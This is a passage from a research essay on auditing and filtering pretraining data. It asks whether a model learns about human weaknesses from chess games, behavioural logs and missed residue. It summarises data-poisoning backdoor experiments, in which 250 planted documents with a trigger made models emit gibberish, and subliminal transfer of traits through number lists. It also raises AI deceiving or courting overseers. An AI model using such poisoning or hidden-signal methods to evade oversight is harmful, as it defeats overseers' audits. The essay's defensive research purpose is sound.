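Knowledge of someone's weaknesses can also be used against them. McIlroy-Young and colleagues warn that a chess player could practise against a model of a particular opponent to improve the odds of beating them. Setting a trap in chess and deceiving an overseer both depend on knowing where a particular person is likely to go wrong, though the two are very different.

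The case for keeping the games is that a skill estimate only summarises how good the moves are, and can be made without representing what the player believes or wants. Karvonen's probe classified games with random openings as low-skill, although no unskilled person had chosen those moves. Two players with the same rating might lose a queen for different reasons, one because she never saw the threat and the other because he saw it and miscalculated, and a single number for skill cannot distinguish them. A model trained only on chess also has no way to connect a player's mistakes with anything else in the player's life.

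*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examines Maia-2, a newer version of Maia that takes a rating as input. The team collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at low ratings and the best move at high ones. They trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a piece is under threat. The probes were about 96% accurate at every rating, so the model still represented threats when it imitated players who overlook them. When the team retrained only the final layer, the model chose the best move 82.8% of the time at the lowest ratings, up from 14.4%.

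Both sides can use this result. Maia-2 contains information about a threat and predicts that a weak player will ignore it, which looks a little like representing what someone else doesn't know. But a low rating might just reduce how much threats influence the predicted move, without the model representing the player's awareness. Jiao and colleagues did not test whether Maia-2 represents that awareness.

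A test could use one chess position that arises in two ways. In one game, a distant bishop has been attacking White's queen for two moves and neither player has reacted. In the other, the bishop has just arrived. The games would be chosen so that a probe estimates the same skill for White in both. If the model relied only on skill and the current position, it would make the same prediction in both games. If it predicted that White is more likely to leave the queen where it is in the first game, it would be using evidence about what this player has noticed.

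Even that could be a shallow rule, such as "pieces that players ignored last time tend to stay put". The next step would be to look for a direction in the activations that represents "White has not noticed the bishop", change it, and see whether the predicted move changes as it should. Karvonen similarly removed a piece from the model's internal board, after which 92% of its moves were legal on the altered board, compared with about 41% without the change.

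Researchers could also test whether anything learned from chess carries over to other behaviour. They could train one model on human games and another on games between programs of varying strength, then train both briefly on shopping records. If the first model learned the shopping records faster, it probably learned something general about people from the chess games. The second model is needed because almost any training can help with a new task. Zhang and colleagues started Allie from GPT-2's weights for this reason, even though GPT-2 was trained on English text.

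Testing for manipulation would take a further step, because a model that only predicts moves isn't trained to win. Researchers could train both models to beat weak human players and look for moves that are bad against a strong opponent but set a trap for a weak one. If the model trained on human games learned to set such traps much sooner than the other, its knowledge of players would be useful for exploiting them.

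Without such tests, the narrow reading fits the chess evidence better, because the models in these studies learned people's skill and habits in a single game. Shopping and browsing records are harder to dismiss because they cover much more of a person's life and could support estimates of many traits at once.

### Asking how the data was generated

An auditor cannot tell from a list of chess moves whether people chose them. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used one model design on two kinds of chess data. They trained Maia-3 on Lichess games, and it predicts 57.1% of human moves. They trained another model on games that the program Leela Chess Zero had played against itself. Both datasets consist of legal chess positions and moves, but an auditor could easily tell them apart from a note of where the games came from.

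The auditor could therefore ask how data was generated instead of what it contains. For chess, this causes little difficulty because a developer who only wants strong play can use self-play games. Versions of Leela built on the Chessformer design have beaten Stockfish in several computer tournaments.

A science corpus is harder, because people affect almost all of its data in some way.

| Data | Human influence |
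|---|---|
| Brightness of a star, from an automatic telescope | An astronomer chose the star |
| Simulated flow of water through a pipe | An engineer chose the settings |
| Temperatures copied into a notebook by hand | The observer rounded some numbers and missed some nights |
| Electricity use of a laboratory | People came and went |
| Published papers | People wrote every word |

A rule that excluded everything affected by a human choice would empty the corpus. Suppose a physics corpus has 55 billion tokens of papers and textbooks, 40 billion of instrument readings and simulations, and 5 billion of equipment logs that record what staff did. Excluding only the logs would remove 5% of the data. Excluding the papers and textbooks as well would remove 60%, including nearly all the explanations of physics.

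The two-move game suggests a more workable rule. A model gains from inferring a hidden type when the data records many choices by the same person or group, so that earlier choices help predict later ones. Equipment logs meet this condition, and a year of an astronomer's decisions to point a telescope at particular stars might too, but a single such decision does not. The auditor would still have to check what papers and textbooks say about people.

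The rule is easy to apply when the data's origins are well documented. Google has listed the main sources of TimesFM-3's training data, so a developer who wanted a similar model without data on human behaviour could leave out the page views and search figures without examining the numbers themselves. The developer would still need to check the rest, because collections of time series often include sales and traffic. Some machine-generated data is also unsafe, such as the tables of numbers that language models write.

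Many tables on the web have no record of their origin. If a series has dates, the auditor can look for a weekly cycle. Few natural processes repeat every seven days, so if a vibration sensor records less movement every Sunday, people are probably the reason. This check would identify the lift log and the electricity readings, but not a list of chess moves, which has no dates.

For data without dates, the auditor could train two small models, only one of which sees the earlier entries, and compare their predictions. Monroe and colleagues made a similar comparison with Maia-3. Its predictions improved substantially when it saw the seven previous positions as well as the current one, but adding another 24 made no significant difference. They suggest that earlier moves reveal a player's plans and weaknesses. But earlier positions can also show whether a player may still castle, a move that the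 rules forbid once the king has moved. A gap between the two models shows that history matters, but the auditor still has to find out why, because earlier entries can help to predict later ones even in data that records no choices, such as thermometer readings.

If a log identifies users by number, the auditor can have the model predict a user's choices twice, once from that user's earlier choices and once from another user's earlier choices in similar situations. If the user's own choices lead to better predictions, the log contains information about individual users or their equipment.

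Instead of deleting a suspect dataset, a developer could break the links between its entries, as in the version of the two-move game with one move per record. A model trained on single chess positions, without ratings or earlier moves, would mostly learn what an average player does. It might still learn a little about skill, because weak players get into positions that strong players avoid. Breaking the links would also work for a table of purchases, but it would make a vibration record useless to a physicist, who needs the readings in order.

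## Training experiments on small or unreadable residues

Closing every blind spot would take a lot of work, so auditors need to know how much the content they miss changes the trained model. Researchers can test this by letting a known amount of unwanted text through a filter and measuring what the model learns from it.

### Missed Spanish text in an English corpus

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to train a model that knew English but not Spanish. They used a language model to translate TinyStories, a synthetic collection of simple children's stories, into Spanish. They then trained 64-million-parameter models on the English stories plus a chosen percentage of the Spanish ones, to simulate text that a filter had missed.

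Even a few missed stories made the models much better at predicting Spanish. A filter with high recall may therefore leave a model with more of the unwanted ability than its recall suggests. But the residue was not small compared with real corpora. If about half of the 1.2 billion training tokens were Spanish, missing 1% of them would leave some 6 million tokens, or about 1% of the filtered corpus. That is close to the highest share of foreign text that Blevins and Zettlemoyer found in corpora for English models. The stories are also simple and alike, which makes their Spanish easy to learn. The test measured knowledge of a language rather than knowledge of people.

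Shilov and colleagues also tested an alternative to filtering. They reserved a small part of the network for Spanish, let the Spanish stories they had labelled change only that part, and deleted it after training. Much of what the model learned from unlabelled Spanish stories ended up there too, so when some stories had gone unnoticed, the deletion removed more of the model's Spanish than filtering did. In a similar test on Wikipedia, the method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%. The method is less promising for a blind spot, because an auditor who doesn't know that a corpus contains base64 has no labelled examples of it.

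### Filtering single tokens

A document can be harmless except for one sentence. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites GPT-2, an early language model that learned basic French from short French phrases in English documents. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens to remove short harmful passages while keeping the rest of the document. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology.

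Rathi and Radford labelled tokens using an existing language model's features, the patterns of internal activity described earlier. They selected 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token medical if at least two of them responded strongly. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with a weaker response, so that it would cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". They trained a smaller classifier to reproduce these labels and ran it on the whole corpus. In one version of the filter, the new model received the flagged tokens as context but was not trained to predict them. A stricter version replaced them with a placeholder.

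Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. They measured the filter's effect by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model, this was about a thirtieth of the computing used to train the filtered model when they deleted whole documents, and less than a seven-thousandth when they replaced single tokens. By the usual rule for matching model size to data, the second figure corresponds to an unfiltered model of about 21 million parameters. That is smaller than any model they list, so they probably got the figure by extending a trend line. Other tests still support a large effect. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, while their scores in subjects outside biology and medicine hardly changed.

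The classifier disagreed with the feature-based labels on about 11% of tokens, so some medical text must have remained. Even so, both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models when each was compared with an unfiltered model of the same size, which suggests that a moderate residue does little harm at these sizes. The filtered models still improved at predicting medical text as they grew, but more slowly than unfiltered ones.

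Rathi and Radford also made the classifier worse on purpose by flipping some of its labels at random. Even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective, while further increases had less effect. Lowering the cut-off, so that the filter removed many more tokens, compensated for a poor classifier in larger models but somewhat reduced performance on other subjects. Token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents, which are easier to produce, did almost as well as those trained on token labels.

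A blind spot lets through whole documents of one kind, unlike flipped labels, which let through scraps of every medical topic. A lower cut-off would not reliably catch those documents. Rathi and Radford also warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that get through, and they call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

### Planted documents

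Some evidence suggests that a small number of documents can change a model's behavior, however large the rest of the corpus is. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each model's training data. Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

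At every model size, planting 250 documents was enough to create a backdoor, but planting 100 was not. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. In another experiment, a half-trained model continued training on documents that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on how many planted documents the model had seen, not on their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor.

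A deliberate trigger is much easier to learn than scattered residue. All 250 documents taught the same rule, and nothing in the clean data contradicted it. By contrast, 250 letters from different people would have little in common beyond ordinary language, and a model might learn almost nothing specific from any of them. Souly and colleagues also knew exactly which behaviour to test for, whereas an auditor doesn't know what a model may have learned from content that nobody noticed.

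Fine-tuning experiments give very different estimates of how much text a filtered model needs to catch up. *DETER* (2026) reports that its largest filtered model predicted medical articles as well as an unfiltered one after fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens of them. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, models filtered for biology needed 85 to 92 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had not caught up after about 300 million. The tests may explain part of the difference, because a model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning their style, whereas answering exam questions requires facts. Fine-tuning also concentrates the text at the end of training, which probably has a stronger effect than spreading the same text through a corpus.

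### Amount and share

A larger corpus can dilute residue, which makes it less harmful if only its share of the corpus matters. But if the absolute amount matters, a larger corpus can increase the harm. For example, a filter that always leaves residue equal to 0.01% of the corpus would leave a million tokens of it in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, and 100 million in a corpus of a trillion.

Souly and colleagues' results are strong evidence that the amount matters for backdoors. For factual knowledge, the share seems to matter too. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that what models learn changes abruptly as the proportion of knowledge-rich data changes, and that the threshold frequency for learning is related to model size by a power law. Rathi and Radford's larger models trained on more data, which presumably contained more missed medical text,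 yet they fell further behind models trained on unfiltered data. This is hard to explain if only the amount of residue matters.

Repetition may matter more than the total amount, which would reconcile these results. A year of door records from one building repeats the same people's habits thousands of times, somewhat as the planted documents repeated one rule. The Russian chat in the earlier example would also be repetitive if it came from one forum. The 2,000 Spanish anecdotes from unrelated websites are less likely to teach a model anything specific, though they could teach it some Spanish. So an auditor with limited time should probably look for large, uniform sources first.

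### Facts that no document states

A model can also learn from many documents that are individually uninformative. In the experiment on unknown cities described earlier, *Connecting the Dots* trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 distances and directions for each city, and the model then named the right city 56% of the time. In the coin experiment, it takes at least 122 flips to tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time with 90% confidence. The researchers could identify the coin from the trained models' answers in 22 of 24 cases with GPT-3.5 and all eight with GPT-4.

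As the 122 flips illustrate, even a perfect learner can't reliably answer a question if the residue contains too few observations to settle it statistically.

In these tasks, a label such as "City 50337" linked the examples, but real residue often has no such label. One task without a label used two hidden arithmetic rules, such as "subtract 1" and "multiply by 3", and chose one at random for each training document. The models learned to produce suitable outputs almost perfectly, but did poorly when they had to identify the two rules, though better than chance. In 2024, the researchers thought that the models then available were unlikely to make such inferences in cases that matter for safety. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, so current models may well be more capable.

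Later experiments used data closer to behavioural records. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which some models trained to take the risky option in a series of two-way choices then described themselves as risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes another in which a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to behave in general as if it were living in the 19th century. As in the Paris example, both effects drew on what the models had already learned from ordinary text.

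### Traits passed on through numbers

In the most extreme case, a reader could check every line of the training data and find nothing suspicious. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one language model can pass a preference to another through lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except such numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining examples.

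The student never saw the instruction about the animal, but when the animal was the wolf, the share of its favourite-animal answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% under the model's usual system prompt (its standing instructions). There was no effect for other animals, such as dolphins.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activations in a roughly constant direction. This shift makes the teacher more likely to mention cats and slightly changes which numbers it picks. A student with the same starting weights can imitate those numbers by learning the same shift, and so acquires the preference for cats. When the team cancelled the shift while the teacher was writing the numbers, the students acquired almost none of the preference.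 In another model, the direction associated with cats would affect numbers differently, which would explain why the effect seldom passes between different models.

Both teams found the effect only when they trained the student with LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest with a moderate number of added weights and disappeared when they trained all the original weights. It also weakened when they removed the system prompt: the student that had mentioned wolves in half its answers then did so in only 12.9%. Pretraining normally updates all the weights, so if the effect occurred only with LoRA, tables of numbers written by a model would be a minor concern in a pretraining corpus.

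Later work contradicts this. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) reported the effect in a small model, Pythia-160M, after training all its weights. The earlier failures probably came from the training settings. Updating all the weights seems to need a different learning rate and many more distinct number lists than LoRA does, so a test with 10,000 examples can easily miss the effect.

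Tang and colleagues also tested whether the teacher and student must share a starting model, as the original experiments suggested. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
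| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different initial weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The rises are increases in the probability of naming the target animal. The last column leaves out students that did not beat every control, so it overstates the typical effect, especially in the lower rows for each family. The effect evidently does not require a shared starting model, but it is far stronger with one. Text may carry traits between models more easily than numbers do. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports, with some caveats, that normal-looking text passed a positive view of New York City or Ronald Reagan between model families.

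When Tang and colleagues used partly trained versions of Pythia as both teacher and student, little of the teacher's preference passed to the student unless the versions came from late in pretraining. Number lists that appear early in a model's pretraining may therefore have little effect on it.

### Finding the hidden signal

In Pythia, much of the signal was in how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, and the students still acquired 40% to 92% of the effect. The OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36%. An auditor could look for unusual frequencies, but would need numbers from the same teacher without the preference for comparison.

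Another approach, related to the gradient filter described earlier, estimates how much each example pushes a model towards a given behaviour. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested three such methods on three models. In one Qwen model, when the preference was for dogs, a tenth of the tokens, chosen by the best method's scores, had the same effect as the full dataset. The method was less successful for elephants. In OLMo-3-7B, scores for whole examples were nearly useless except for dogs. An auditor would also have to name the suspected preference in advance, since the scores measure influence on a particular behaviour.

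Checking the trained model may be easier than checking its training data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), which extends the effect beyond language models, uses the changes in a student's weights to identify the traits it acquired, without access to the training data. This relied on having the model from before fine-tuning for comparison. For a model trained from scratch, the only such earlier version is its random initial weights.

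### Data produced by people

Subliminal learning provides little evidence about records of human behaviour. The explanation that best fits its strong effects is that the teacher and student models share starting weights, which people and language models do not. The skill estimates in chess models come instead from patterns in the moves. The number experiments are mainly a reason to exclude model-written data of unknown origin.

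The way someone selects data can also give it a hidden trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment with an existing collection of prompts, each paired with a preferred and a rejected answer. The researchers gave a model an instruction that encouraged a trait, such as flattery, and measured how much the instruction strengthened its preference for the preferred answer. They kept the pairs with the largest increases. Several different models trained on these pairs became more flattering than models trained on a random selection.

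No biased teacher wrote those answers, so the same method might also work on text written by people. An ordinary filter is unlikely to select so precisely, but it can still change a corpus in ways its developers did not intend. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of French and English models, found that some quality filters increased the proportion of leaked test questions in the training data. An auditor should therefore check a corpus again after filtering, and not only for the content the filter was meant to remove.

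### A design for a residue experiment

Shilov and colleagues' experiment covers one missed language. A fuller experiment would also plant encoded text and behavioural records. It would use facts about people that a model could not learn elsewhere in the corpus. Researchers could start with a carefully audited corpus of mathematics and physics, invent 200 people with jobs, friendships and daily habits, and produce documents about them in four formats.

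| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| English prose | A diary entry on why Jana leaves work early on Thursdays |
| Slovak prose | The same entry in Slovak |
| Base64 | The English entry, encoded |
| Door log | Jana's arrivals and departures, with a number instead of her name |

Each corpus would contain 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 or 64,000 planted documents of one format, and models of 500 million parameters would be trained on either 5 billion or 20 billion tokens. Counting documents is better than counting tokens, because the same diary entry usually takes more tokens in base64 than in plain text.

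With these document counts, the effects of amount and share can be tested separately. The large corpus with 4,000 planted documents has the same amount of residue as the small corpus with 4,000, but the same share as the small corpus with 1,000. If the model trained on the large corpus learns about as much as the small-corpus model with 4,000, learning depends on the amount of residue rather than its share. If it learns only as much as the small-corpus model with 1,000, diluting the residue reduces what the model learns from it.

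Each model needs a control trained on scrambled residue. For prose, the researchers would shuffle the facts among the invented people, and for the door log they would shuffle the user numbers among the rows. A model that does no better than this control has learned nothing about particular people. It could still have learned something about people in general, so the experiment also needs models trained with no residue. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning can shift a model's preferences even when the data contains no preferences, and that such shifts can appear and then reverse during training. The researchers should therefore test each model at several points during training.

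The simplest test measures how well a model predicts new documents about the same people in the same format. The researchers could then ask it questions in English to see whether anything it learned from the Slovak or encoded entries carries over. For the door log, they could probe the model for facts such as who works nights and compare the results with those from an untrained network, as in the chess study. They could also fine-tune every model on ordinary text about people and see whether those trained on residue learn faster than the clean ones.

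Kumar and Garrabrant worried about a system that aims for its overseers' approval, which none of these tests measures directly. To test for this, the researchers could fine-tune each model on a few hundred engineering plans with one reviewer's ratings and have it predict that reviewer's ratings of new plans. If models trained on residue did better than the clean models, the missed content would have made it easier for them to learn what an overseer likes.

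A model trained only on physics may never learn to read base64, so the researchers should repeat the run with the largest base64 dose, adding a few thousand physics sentences in both plain and encoded form. If only the model trained with these added sentences learns about Jana, an auditor could worry less about encoded text in corpora that contain no examples of how to decode it.

With three runs of each combination, the main experiment would train 198 models, which together would need less than 40% of the computing for one of Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter models. The money saved would be well spent on repeating a few of the doses with a much larger model, since Rathi and Radford warn about models that can learn from very few examples.
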